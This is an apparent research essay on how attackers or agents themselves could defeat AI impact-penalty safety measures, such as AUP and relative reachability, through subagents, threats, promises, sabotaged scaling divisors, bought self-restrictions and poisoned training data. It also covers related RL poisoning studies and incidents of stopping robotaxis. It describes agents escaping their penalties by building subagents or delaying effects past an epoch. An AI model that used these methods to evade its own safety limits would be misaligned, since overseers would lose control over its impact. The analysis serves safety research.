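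Since AUP imagines the first robot switching to one of its other goals, the robot can program the subagent to help or hinder it in exactly that situation, by just enough to keep the measured ability constant:

Qᵢ(s, build) = Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The robot never switches goals, so the subagent never has to carry out that part of its program and can otherwise act freely.

How much freedom the subagent gets depends on the baseline and the deviation measure. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through the combinations in small grid worlds. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the subagent has no restrictions. Inaction rollouts make the stepwise baseline behave like an inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. The subagent can then gain abilities that the first robot is not allowed to gain, but it still has to avoid actually achieving the other goals. In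 the corridor, it could learn to teleport but could not put the first robot on the red button.

Measures that penalize only losses are more robust. In one of Armstrong's worlds, there is only one pair of legs. If the robot gives them to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. He concluded that subagents largely prevent AUP from limiting power, but not relative reachability from keeping options open. He also thought the problem went beyond subagents, because an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that made itself unable to turn could drive straight past a button it was not supposed to be able to reach.

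In comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna replied that better-chosen goals would limit the problem. The red-button goal rewards only the first robot for being at the button. If it rewarded anyone for pressing the button, a subagent that pressed it during the rollout would add to the penalty. A designer could also include a goal that rewards reaching any state other than the one before the subagent was built. Armstrong answered that building the subagent would have to be penalized more than doing the job safely. Turner called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement.

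### Could an outsider take the subagent's place?

A commenter on Armstrong's illustrated post observed that the penalty does not distinguish between subagents and humans. That suggests an outsider could serve the same purpose as a subagent, although nobody appears to have tested this. An outsider would even have some advantages, since the robot doesn't have to build anything and has no control over the outsider's abilities. Armstrong found that this lack of control allowed a subagent to gain power without adding to the first agent's penalty.

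Suppose an attacker controls a gate on the warehouse robot's short route and will open it in exchange for the robot's key to a locked cage. The robot uses AUP, and ten of its other goals, each worth 1 point, require access to the cage. Giving up the key would carry a penalty of 10 points, so the delivery would score 10 − 1 − 10 = −1, and the robot would take the detour, which scores 7. The attacker then promises to return the key whenever the robot comes to the cage. If the robot believes this, it expects to still be able to achieve all ten goals, so there is no penalty and handing over the key scores 9.

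If q is the probability that the attacker would keep the promise, the penalty is 10 × (1 − q), and the robot hands over the key when q is above 80%. The attacker will probably never have to keep the promise, because the robot's job is delivering parcels and it has no reason to visit the cage. A penalty that counts only losses doesn't help, because a robot that trusts the promise sees no loss.

The attacker is more limited in what they can do with the key. If the attacker empties the cage in the robot's rollout, goals that depend on the cage's contents become harder to achieve, and the robot is penalized. Copying confidential documents would not change the robot's abilities, so it would add no penalty. Krakovna's suggestion would catch some of these cases, since a goal that rewards anyone for opening the cage would be affected by the attacker's visit, but the designer would need to have thought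 of the cage in advance.

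## How do the measurement and scaling of the penalty help or hinder an attacker?

An attacker can make the actual world differ from the baseline, but the deviation measure determines how many points the robot loses for the difference. Some measures assign no penalty to certain threats. Others have a maximum, or divide the penalty by a quantity an outsider can tamper with. The attacks below are deduced from the published formulas, and nobody appears to have tested them.

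### Threats and promises

Suppose the warehouse has 12 machines that the robot cannot repair, and each one counts as an object. An attacker can commit to breaking or repairing all 12, depending on what the robot does. The table gives the robot's net score for delivering its parcel. Idling scores 0 in every row.

| The attacker's commitment | All changes count | Only losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Break 12 working machines if the robot idles | 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
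| Repair 12 broken machines if the robot idles | −3 | 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 |
| Break 12 working machines if the robot delivers | −3 | −3 |
| Repair 12 broken machines if the robot delivers | −3 | 9 |

If the penalty counts all changes, the robot idles in every row. Even a grateful customer's promise to repair the machines in return for the parcel would stop the delivery, because the repairs would count as changes too.

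If only losses count, threatening to do damage while the robot idles no longer works, because working machines are not a loss compared with broken ones. But promising repairs works as well as ever. The baseline then contains 12 repaired machines, and the robot forfeits them by making its delivery. (The third row is the tripwire threat, which works under both rules.)

As with the caged crates, the attacker must follow through once the robot stands idle, and the robot must assign a probability above 75% to this. The same thing could happen without an attacker, for instance if a maintenance firm services the machines only while the robot is parked.

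The offer also has to expire, because relative reachability and AUP both measure what the robot could still do later. If it can deliver the parcel now and collect the repairs by standing idle afterwards, it loses little. With the discount of 0.99 per step that Krakovna and colleagues used, a 20-step delay reduces the value of the repairs by about 18%. For 12 machines, that is a loss of 2.2 points, which is too small to stop a delivery worth 9.

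### A cupboard full of switches

The promised improvement can be useless to the owner, because relative reachability weights every state equally and a few trivial objects can account for most of the states.

Suppose a locked cupboard contains ten switches that do nothing. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so the robot can reach 1,024 times as many states with the cupboard open as with it locked. If an attacker offers to open the cupboard for good, but only if the robot stays idle now, working forfeits 1,023 of every 1,024 states. The penalty is 0.999 before weighting, and it cannot exceed 1. By the same arithmetic, breaking one vase gives a penalty of 0.5, and the robot would have to break ten vases to lose the same share of states as it does by forgoing the switches.

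Krakovna and colleagues point out that people care far more about reaching some states than others, and suggest giving each state a weight that the agent could learn from human feedback. Low weights for the switch settings would make the offer useless. AUP's penalty similarly depends on its list of other goals. If none of them involves the switches, opening the cupboard doesn't change the penalty.

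### Penalties with a maximum

A maximum can help an attacker who wants the robot to do harm. The clearest case is the unreachability measure, which penalizes only the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

d(s′, b) = 1 − R(s′; b)

If the agent can no longer reach the baseline b from its actual state s′, R is 0 and the penalty is 1, no matter how much more the agent destroys.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem, without an attacker, in a grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box to the right, where it remains movable, or take a shorter path and push it into a corner, where it gets stuck. Neither push can be undone exactly, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on a different side of the box from where it started. Both pushes therefore carry the maximum penalty, and the agent chose the corner. It scored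 0 with all three baselines, but close to the best score of 1 with relative reachability or the AUP measure.

An attacker could create the same situation by breaking a cup. Suppose the warehouse robot uses the starting-state baseline with a maximum penalty of 4 points, and six crates stand on its short route. The robot can return the parcel later, so a careful delivery by the detour carries no penalty and nets 10 − 2 = 8, while smashing through the crates nets 10 − 4 = 6. Once the attacker has broken the cup, the robot can no longer restore the starting state by either route. The detour now nets 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 and the short route still nets 6, so the robot smashes the crates. A higher penalty weight would not change its choice, since both routes carry the same penalty.

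The other baselines require more of the attacker. If the cup would have broken anyway, the inaction baseline contains a broken cup too, so the attacker must make the breakage depend on the robot working. The stepwise baseline resets at every step, so the attacker needs each action to trigger something irreversible, such as a sealed counter that advances whenever the robot moves. Every move would then carry the maximum penalty, and a destructive move would be penalized no more than a harmless one.

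Relative reachability also has a maximum, which it approaches gradually. With n vases broken, the penalty is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the first vase adds 0.5 and the eleventh adds less than 0.0005. This gives the attacker another use for the ten switches. Suppose they are out in the open when the designer chooses the penalty's weight, and the attacker later jams them permanently. The robot can now reach only 1 in 1,024 of the states it could reach before. Breaking a vase removes half of those, but the formula still divides by the total number of possible states, so the penalty for breaking it falls from 1/2 to 1/2,048. If the designer had set the weight to give a penalty of 6 points for a broken vase, the penalty would now be about 0.006 points. This works with all three baselines, and the warehouse otherwise runs as usual.

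### The paperclip machine

A divisor that adapts to the robot's situation would prevent that collapse, but an attacker may be able to tamper with the divisor itself. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the small reference action is making one paperclip, which a device does when the agent sends it a signal. The agent works out the penalty for sending the signal, which Turner called the ImpactUnit, and divides all its other penalties by it:

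scaled penalty = Penalty / (N × ImpactUnit)

N is a whole number that sets how much impact the designers allow. The agent's task is worth at most 1, so the agent never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1.

The formula fails if the ImpactUnit is zero. For that case, Turner gave every action except the null action a penalty of 1.01, which forces the agent to do nothing. The agent could also signal that it had entered this state, so that people could take it offline. This is a sensible failsafe, but it lets an attacker stop the robot by unplugging the paperclip machine. Sending the signal would then have the same effect as doing nothing. An attacker could also make the ImpactUnit zero by instantly replacing the wire and power that the machine used, since making a paperclip would then use up none of the robot's resources.

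Turner also suggested a more robust version, in which the agent measures 50 similar small acts, takes the lowest nonzero result, and keeps the lowest such value it has ever calculated. Unplugging one machine no longer does anything, because the agent ignores a zero as long as some other act has an effect. But an attacker can still succeed by weakening one machine. If the attacker convinces the robot for a single step that the machine is 99% likely to be jammed, the expected effect of the signal falls to a hundredth of normal. An ImpactUnit of 0.5 becomes 0.005 and stays there. For an action with a raw penalty of 0.1 and N = 1, the scaled penalty rises from 0.2 to 20, and repairing the machine doesn't bring it back down.

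The designers could compensate by raising N from 1 to 100. But if they have misjudged the cause, they will allow the agent 100 times the impact they intended.

The robot might not repair the machine itself, either. To stop the agent from inflating the ImpactUnit, Turner gave a penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expects to increase it. In the simpler version, where the agent remeasures the unit at each step, repairing a jammed machine incurs this penalty because the agent expects the repair to increase the unit.

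An attacker who wanted harmful acts to look small would have a much harder time. Wiring the signal to a whole factory would inflate the ImpactUnit, but the agent would keep using the lowest earlier value, so the attacker would need to act before the first measurement and inflate the impact of all 50 acts. Turner meant the unit to be at most the impact of making a paperclip, so errors tend to make the agent too cautious, which helps an attacker who wants to paralyze it.

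### Using up the allowance

The 2018 proposal also keeps a running total of penalties. To explain why, Turner gave the example of a button that the agent expects to be worth 0.5, with a penalty of 0.1 per press. The agent would never plan to press it more than five times. But if each press failed and the agent forgot the earlier penalties, it might keep pressing indefinitely. Turner therefore subtracted past penalties from the value of every plan except doing nothing. The total resets to zero at the end of a long period called an epoch.

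An attacker could use up the allowance by making the robot fail repeatedly. Suppose a delivery is worth the full 1 to the robot, each attempt has a scaled penalty of 0.3, and the attacker blocks every attempt at the last moment. The first attempt looks worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, the second 0.4 and the third 0.1. After three failures the robot has accumulated 0.9 in penalties, so a fourth attempt would be worth −0.2 and the robot stops. For the rest of the epoch, which was 100 years in Turner's example, it will also turn down any other job worth less than 0.9 plus that job's own penalty.

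This assumes that the robot expects each attempt to succeed. A robot that learned from its failures would give up sooner, with more of its allowance left.

An attacker could also exploit the end of the epoch. Turner noted that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end approaches, and that an agent might try "impact shunting", or delaying an effect until the epoch is over. An outsider could arrange the delay, for example by agreeing to hold a dangerous shipment until the new epoch begins. Turner's intent verification might rule this out if storing the shipment didn't help with the robot's task.

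### What the published versions kept

The AUP papers are simpler. In 2019, Turner and colleagues left out the rule for a zero unit, the lowest past value and the running total. They mentioned dividing by the penalty of some mild action as an option, but their experiments used a different divisor:

reward − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), with Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Scale is the total reward the agent could collect under its other goals if it took the null action now, and λ is the penalty's weight. If an attacker removes half of what the robot could do, the penalties and Scale both halve, so the trick with the jammed switches fails.

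This divisor affects losses and gains very differently. The other goals never give negative rewards, so an action cannot lose the agent more than Scale, and the scaled penalty for a loss is at most 1. Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 and a task reward of 1, so a loss in a single step leaves at least 0.33 of the reward for finishing the task. When they raised λ above 1, the agent never finished. Reaching the goal ended the episode and every chance to pursue the other goals, so the agent would have lost the whole of Scale, and the penalty would have exceeded the task reward.

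A tripwire threat or a promise of repairs would therefore have to cause losses over more than one step. Two steps that each removed 90% of the agent's remaining abilities would add a penalty of 2 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 1.21, which is enough.

The scaled penalty for gains has no such limit. If idling would leave the agent with a fraction f of its abilities, and acting would preserve them all, the scaled penalty for acting is (1 − f)/f. At a λ of 0.67, the penalty exceeds the reward once f is below about 0.4. An attacker could therefore stop this agent in one step by threatening to destroy just over 60% of its abilities if it idled. The same threat fails against a measure that counts only losses. Combining the divisor with a loss-only rule would block both kinds of one-step attack, but the loss-only version of AUP is the one that disabled its off-switch.

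The following year, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) dropped the divisor. They averaged the changes across the other goals and multiplied the result by λ. They tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which coloured cells live, die and spread. In the task where new cells appeared at random, an AUP agent whose penalty used only one other goal collected 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of its side effects.

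If the penalty has no divisor, an attacker has no reference quantity to sabotage, but the method depends heavily on a well-chosen λ. The agent grew more cautious when the researchers raised λ's final value from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. An attacker who could make the measured changes several times larger might get the same result without touching λ.

The timing of an attack would matter. The agent built its other goal from images gathered during 100,000 steps of random exploration, spent another million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, and then stopped updating that estimate. A promise made after that would probably have no effect, because the agent would not have learned what it implied. An attacker who controlled the exploration phase could influence what the penalty measured for the rest of training.

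The same experiments included an agent that lost reward for every cell that differed from the starting state. Where new cells appeared at random, it moved erratically and usually earned nothing. This shows how a constantly changing environment can keep an agent penalized for every change from earning reward, although the random cells were not designed to hinder it.

### Selling restrictions to an agent

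Armstrong points out that an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions. This applies to AUP and relative reachability, but not to a plain count of moved objects. In 2020, he argued that agents penalized by measures like AUP and relative reachability will accept some loss to rule out actions they would never take.

In his example, a robot earns r the first time it stands on a blue button eight steps away. Its only other goal under AUP is worth p the first time it stands on a red button. From n steps away, that goal is worth pγⁿ, so moving toward or away from the red button carries a penalty. The direct path to the blue button starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three and ends seven steps away. A second path keeps its distance from the red button but takes 46 steps.

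Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south for the next n turns, where n is greater than 30. The red button lies to the south, so the robot cannot reach it in fewer than n + 3 turns, wherever it walks in the meantime. The robot is penalized once for the block and not at all for the walk. The last column uses γ = 0.9, r = 2, p = 1 and n = 31.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
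| Walk straight to the blue button | rγ⁸ | 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) | 0.36 |
| Go the long way round | rγ⁴⁶ | 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | −0.86 |
| Block south, then walk straight | rγ⁸ | p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) | 0.41 |

The robot would not have gone south anyway. It gives up the option only because the penalty depends on what it could have done. Armstrong called this time inconsistency, meaning that the agent would give up reward now to limit its later choices. He warned that the environment could exploit this to take reward from the agent and give nothing in return.

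The example is more sensitive to its parameters than it looks. With n above 30, blocking beats the direct walk only if γ is below about 0.91. A block of 12 turns, which is long enough to cover the walk, beats it for every γ below 1. But the advantage is 0.23 at γ = 0.9 and less than 0.001 at γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used in 2019, so a far-sighted robot would gain almost nothing from blocking in this room.

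An outsider who could supply the block could demand something in return. Suppose the warehouse robot uses AUP, and its short route passes a cage that briefly makes several other goals easier to reach, for a penalty of 4. The short route nets 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 and the detour nets 7. The outsider offers a steering lock that keeps the robot from turning toward the cage during the trip. If the lock itself carries a penalty of 0.5, the short route nets 8.5, which is 1.5 more than the detour. The robot would therefore agree to carry two crates for the outsider, even if it lost 0.5 points on each, provided that moving them doesn't affect its other goals. The lock opens after the trip, and the outsider can make the same offer before the next one. If the lock fails to open, the owner has a robot that cannot steer properly.

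Rohin Shah questioned where the inconsistency comes from, since AUP gives the agent an ordinary reward function, and agents that maximize one normally have no reason to restrict themselves. He said the argument works because it treats the block as outside the environment but still affecting the penalty. If the environment includes the block, the agent is consistent, but its reward then depends on whether its actions are restricted, which designers presumably don't want. This also explains how *Towards a New Impact Measure* could prove that AUP is consistent as long as the ImpactUnit stays constant. The proof shows that the agent expects to score a plan the same way later, but not that it will refuse to accept a penalty to have its actions blocked.

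Turner thought Armstrong had found a key problem in impact measurement, and agreed that it also affects the other baselines. But he added that self-restriction is sometimes welcome. An agent might accept limits that let it gain power only in one narrow area instead of in general. This is a benefit if the designer chooses the limits, but a seller would choose limits that served its own interests.

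In a follow-up, Armstrong traced the cause to these measures' search over the agent's possible future actions, not to the stepwise baseline's constant resetting. A penalty without that search gives the agent no reason to shrink its list of available actions. He warned against relying on this distinction, because a robot that keeps the command "go south" but enters a state where the command does nothing has restricted itself just as effectively.

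## Have such attacks been demonstrated, and what do they cost the attacker?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly attacks an impact baseline. The gridworld agents that took the sushi or put the vase back on its belt had no opponent. Neither did the agents in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), though they also faced patterns of cells that appeared at random. An impact penalty gave them a reason to destroy the new patterns, because doing so brought the world closer to its starting state. As a result, they did more damage to those patterns than agents with no penalty. An attacker who could place the patterns would probably have provoked the same response.

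Much more research covers attacks on reinforcement learning in general. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five usual targets: the environment and the agent's observations, rewards, actions and policy (the rule it uses to choose actions). Baselines are not on the list, but some of this work is relevant because an attacker could reach a baseline through the environment or the observations.

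### Making every alternative worse

The closest evidence comes from environment poisoning, in which an attacker changes an agent's surroundings or rewards so that it adopts the behaviour the attacker wants. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this with small changes. The attacker picks a target behaviour, which specifies one action for every state, and then alters either the rewards or the dynamics (the probabilities of what follows each action). The attack succeeds if the target behaviour then yields a higher average reward than every alternative, by at least ε.

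The number of alternative policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to make the target policy outperform those that differ from it in a single state. In their test world with four states and two actions, this reduces the number of comparisons from 15 to 4.

Suppose the attacker leaves the rewards for the target behaviour alone and changes only the rewards for deviating from it. The best attack is then

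R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − max(0, (ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ′)

R(s, a) is the original reward for taking action a in state s, and R̂(s, a) is the altered reward. The target behaviour earns an average of ρ per step. An agent that deviates from it only by taking action a in s earns an average of ρ′ and spends a share μ′ of its time in s. If ρ is 0.2, ρ′ is 0.3 and μ′ is 0.25, then to make the target behaviour better than deviating by a margin of 0.1 per step, the attacker has to set R̂(s, a) below R(s, a) by (0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.25 = 0.8.

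This attack only subtracts reward from unwanted actions, and so does an impact penalty. An attacker who could add the right amount of impact to each unwanted action would therefore get the same result without changing the reward signal. This is a deduction, since the agents in the study had no impact penalty.

Rakhsha and colleagues also describe an attack that changes only the dynamics. The attacker finds the state with the worst prospects and makes unwanted actions more likely to lead there, much as a tripwire threat does. This can fail, for example when every state gives the same reward, because the attacker then has no worse state to threaten. Similarly, a warehouse robot rewarded only for deliveries would ignore a threat to break 12 objects it doesn't need. An impact penalty makes the threat work because the robot then loses reward whenever anything in the warehouse breaks.

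In the simulations, an agent moved left or right among the four states, and the attacker wanted it to go right in every state. The agent learned from experience and didn't know that anyone was interfering. When the attacker changed only the outcomes of going left, the agent learned to go right, and the attacker's average cost per step fell towards zero. When the attacker also changed the outcomes of going right, the total cost kept rising in proportion to time, because the attacker was still altering outcomes when the agent obeyed.

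The average cost falls because the agent tries the unwanted actions less often over time. If the number of attempts equalled the square root of the number of steps, the attacker would intervene 100 times in the first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in the first million. However, the largest single change can be much bigger when the attacker is not allowed to alter the target behaviour. Attacks on the dynamics also became impossible in this world once the required margin exceeded 0.85, while attacks on the rewards were always possible.

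*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), an extended version of the original study, concludes that an attacker can easily teach any target behaviour under mild conditions. But the attacker in the original study knows all the rewards and dynamics in advance. The warehouse attacker needs to know less, because any threat that would lose the robot more than 9 points will stop it.

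Some environments resist this kind of attack. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies environments in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, so changing the reward for one action also changes it for other actions with the same features. It gives a test for whether an attacker can make the target actions strictly best without changing the rewards for those actions. If the attacker can, the total cost of the attack grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Otherwise, the cost has to grow in proportion to that number, even when the agent uses a standard learning method with no special protection.

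Adding a penalty of 12 to both delivery and idling did not change the warehouse robot's choice, because the difference between the two stayed the same. By analogy, a deviation measure would resist attack if nobody could raise the penalty for useful work without also raising it for idling. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues did not study impact penalties, and they warn that their guarantee may not hold when the weighted sum only approximates the real environment.

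### Bystanders and missing moves

An attacker may not need to control the environment. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystander agents to make other agents fail. The bystanders took no part in the victims' task and could not see the victims' rewards or inner workings. They saw only their own surroundings and learned at the end of each episode how the victims had done. They earned reward when the victims suffered damage or delay.

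In a battle between two teams of eight in the video game StarCraft II, the victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8%. In a driving simulation with three victim cars and three bystander cars on a highway, the success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one victim and three bystanders, it fell from 72% to 28%.

These results make it more plausible that someone with no special access could stop a trained agent, but they don't show that the agent would stop because of its caution. The victims' learned policies were fixed, so the bystanders could exploit any mistakes in them. A tripwire threat, by contrast, would work even on a robot that predicts everything correctly. The bystanders also needed a lot of practice, about two million episodes in one of the StarCraft tests, whereas the warehouse attacker only has to do some arithmetic.

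*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) tests a more powerful attacker, which can delete some of an agent's legal moves before the agent chooses but must always leave at least one. In a poker game with 40 cards, the agent's average result per hand was −0.09 with all its moves, −0.63 when moves disappeared at random and −3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove. In a smaller version of the game, the attacker still did more damage when random removal affected the same number of decisions. The agent's result was −2.32 with the attacker and −1.03 with random removal.

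A large enough impact penalty has a similar effect, because an agent that always picks the highest score will never choose a move that scores below idling. But the move is still available, so the agent can take it as soon as it stops believing the threat. Kujur's agents were missing the moves altogether, and further training with those moves did not help them recover.

Another of Kujur's tests suggests that a low-impact agent might escape an attack by taking a different route. An agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid while a predator tried to intercept it. Its average reward was 0.70 with all its moves available and −0.58 when the attacker chose a move to remove at each position. When "up" was removed everywhere, it still averaged 0.71 because it found another way round. An attacker who threatens the same response on one route may only make the warehouse robot take a detour. To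 stop it completely, the attacker would have to threaten that response on every useful route.

Kujur assumes the attacker controls the simulator or platform. Even without seeing the victim's private card, the attacker lowered the result to −1.71, compared with −0.98 for random removal.

### Cars that stop for cardboard boxes

Outsiders have already exploited caution in real machines. Self-driving cars often stop when they are unsure, and in *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to trigger this with ordinary objects. Because a car ought to stop for an obstacle in front of it, the attacker could not block the road and could only place objects where a sensible driver would have carried on.

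Researchers searched three planning programs from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently. One of the nine looked like a programming error, and the other eight came from overly cautious settings or rules.

In one simulation, cardboard boxes stood on both sides of an empty road. The Autoware driving software required 1.2 metres of clearance from any obstacle, so the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. A repeat of the test with a real car in a car park used a cardboard box and a bin. For safety, a person drove the car while the software processed its sensor data, and the software produced a decision to stop in every frame.

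Apollo had a different weakness at four-way stop signs, where it waited for vehicles that had arrived earlier. It counted bicycles up to five metres from a lane as vehicles, even if they were parked, and two of them could defeat its time limits and keep it waiting forever.

Choosing the clearance for these cars poses the same dilemma as choosing the weight of an impact penalty. Reducing the clearance would make the attack harder but, as Wan and colleagues note, might cause collisions. They suggest letting the clearance depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room, but leave designing such a rule to future work.

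Activists in San Francisco used an even simpler method. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) described members of Safe Street Rebel running up to an empty robotaxi and putting a traffic cone on its hood. The car flashed its lights and stayed where it was. The group had done this dozens of times in a few months. A video quoted by Fortune (2023) told viewers to make sure the car was empty and said that "anyone can do it".

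Neither Waymo nor Cruise, the companies running the cars, explained to reporters why a cone had this effect, so it isn't clear whether the software was too cautious, as in the tests by Wan and colleagues, or a car with a cone on its hood has good reason to stop.

People can also stop a car by standing in front of it. KQED reported that two men did this to a Waymo in San Francisco in 2024 while demanding a passenger's phone number. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a press report that, in November 2026, a man in Denver was trapping Waymos so that they couldn't pull away and throwing eggs at them. These people are exploiting a rule that almost everyone wants the cars to follow. Better software can correct excessive caution around cardboard boxes, but letting the cars drive into people would be far worse than letting strangers stop them.

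Stopping a driverless car is not always safe for its passengers. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a passenger who spent about 10 minutes in a motionless Waymo while two vandals attacked it and shattered the windshield. He couldn't honk the horn or get customer service to move the car. It is unclear what had stopped the car, but the case shows that an attacker can make a null action, such as staying still, dangerous after the designer has judged it safe.

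### Does any deployed system compute an impact penalty?

No deployed system is publicly known to compute an impact penalty, and nothing suggests that the robotaxis do. The robotaxi incidents show that outsiders will exploit a predictable tendency to stop, but not that anyone has moved a baseline. Impact penalties still appear to be confined to research. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses a stepwise inaction baseline in an experimental agent, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies a penalty modelled on AUP to language-model agents in benchmark tests.

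The second of these methods gives some idea of what an attack on a language-model agent might look like. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each action the agent proposes. They also score a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, and its weight λ changes after every step:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

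Here ℓ is 1 if the action led to a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets how quickly the weight changes. If α is 5%, one violation raises the weight by 0.95η and each step without a violation lowers it by 0.05η, so the agent needs 19 such steps to bring the weight back down after one violation.

An attacker could therefore try to cause violations whenever the agent does something useful. If this happened in more than 1 in 20 steps, the weight would keep rising until the agent chose only the default. The method's guarantee covers violations but not lost work. This attack is deduced from the formula. The published tests did not test it, because their adversary was a misaligned agent that weaker overseers had to restrain.

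If an agent had only a written instruction to limit side effects, the attacker would have no formula to exploit. A threat to break 12 objects might still influence the agent, but the attacker couldn't calculate in advance that 12 would be enough.

### When the attacker has to pay

The cost of an attack depends largely on when the attacker has to keep their word. The table covers four of the attacks on the warehouse robot.

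| What the attacker arranges | What the attacker wants | When the attacker has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Break 12 objects if the robot delivers | The robot stays idle | Only if the threat fails |
| Move 12 caged crates if the robot idles | The robot stays idle | Only if the plan succeeds |
| Move six reachable crates if the robot idles | The robot works and moves them itself | Only if the plan fails |
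| Install a device that breaks 12 objects if the robot delivers | The robot stays idle | Only during installation |

Suppose the attacker gains 3 points each time the robot stops and loses 2 points each time they break the objects or move the caged crates. An attacker who always follows through on the tripwire threat gains 3 points when it works and loses 2 when it doesn't, so they come out ahead on average if it works more than 40% of the time. If it works on 100 jobs in a row, the attacker gains 300 points and loses none. Stopping the robot 100 times with the caged crates also gains the attacker 300 points but loses them 200, because they have to move the crates every time.

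*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that retaliation can make a threat much less attractive. In its example, suppose Bob is certain to destroy $2,000 of Alice's money if she carries out her threat against his. Carrying it out would then cost her $2,500 instead of $500, so the $1,000 she demands would be two-fifths of her possible loss instead of twice it. The risk of prosecution could have the same effect for the warehouse attacker.

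Retaliation is a weaker deterrent when the attacker doesn't expect to carry out the plan. If the robot moves the six reachable crates, the attacker has broken nothing, and the owner may not know there was a plan. The owner would have to detect and punish the plan itself, which is hard if it looks like an ordinary backup arrangement.

Carrying out a threat can also benefit the attacker by making later threats more believable. For example, an attacker who faced 50 robots with a shared memory might break the 12 objects once and then threaten all 50 robots. But a reputation for making threats can lose an attacker opportunities to cooperate, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that this loss usually matters more.

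### Getting the robot to believe it

A threat that is easy to make still fails if the robot doesn't believe it. Suppose the robot judges the attacker by their record, and they have carried out nine of their ten threats. It then puts the chance that they will carry out the next one at 90%, well above the 75% needed to stop a delivery with 12 objects. If the attacker doesn't carry out the next two threats, the rate falls to 9 out of 12, or exactly 75%. A third empty threat lowers it to 69%, and the robot resumes deliveries.

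But a robot that gives in and stays idle gets no new evidence about what would happen if it made a delivery, so its estimate stays at 90% even if the attacker has lost interest or left the building.

A robot that keeps moving the six reachable crates has the same problem, and it can continue indefinitely because of an untested promise.

A robot that is better at predicting people won't necessarily be safer, because it would recognize sincere threats as well as bluffs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that the side with worse predictions can have an advantage, because its opponent can verify its commitments. A person who really intended to break the objects might therefore have more power over a robot that could read their intentions than over one that couldn't.

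An attacker can avoid the problem by using a machine. For example, they could run a string from a gate on the robot's route to a shelf of 12 glasses, so that opening the gate pulls the shelf over. The robot only has to believe that the string will hold, not anything about the attacker's character, because the glasses will fall even if the attacker regrets the plan.

A person can do something similar without any equipment by standing in front of a car. The car doesn't have to predict whether the person will carry out a threat, because its own movement would cause the harm. The person takes a risk and has to stay there for as long as they want the car to wait.

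Unlike a promise, a device can be removed. If the robot can unhook the string for 0.5 points of effort and 1 point of penalty, it nets 10 − 1 − 1.5 = 7.5 and makes its delivery. The device is also evidence, because anyone who finds a string tied to a shelf of glasses can see that something is wrong.

### Planting evidence

The robot's penalty depends on its predictions, so the attacker may not need a real threat or a device. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes how an attacker can make an agent learn false dynamics by altering what it observes, without changing the real dynamics or knowing exactly what they are. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can influence only the data used to train an agent's world model. Even small errors in that model can grow as the agent plans further ahead,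 which is a concern for inaction rollouts because they may cover many steps. Neither attack targets a baseline, so the examples below are deductions.

An attacker needs far fewer fake records if each one contains a larger loss. Suppose the robot estimates what follows a delivery by averaging over its records, and it has 50 genuine records of deliveries after which nothing broke. An undisturbed delivery is worth 9 points and each broken object loses one, so the robot stops delivering when the expected loss exceeds 9. With 12 broken objects in each fake record, the attacker needs 151 fakes, because they must make up more than three-quarters of all the records. With 100 broken objects in each, five fakes are enough, because the expected loss is then 100 × 5/55 = 9.1 points.

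Distorting the robot's estimate of the idle world can take even less effort, because a busy robot has few records of it. Suppose the robot has stood idle only twice, and no crates moved either time. An attacker who adds seven records of crates moving while it was idle raises the apparent chance of such movement to 7 out of 9, or 78%, which is enough for both crate attacks.

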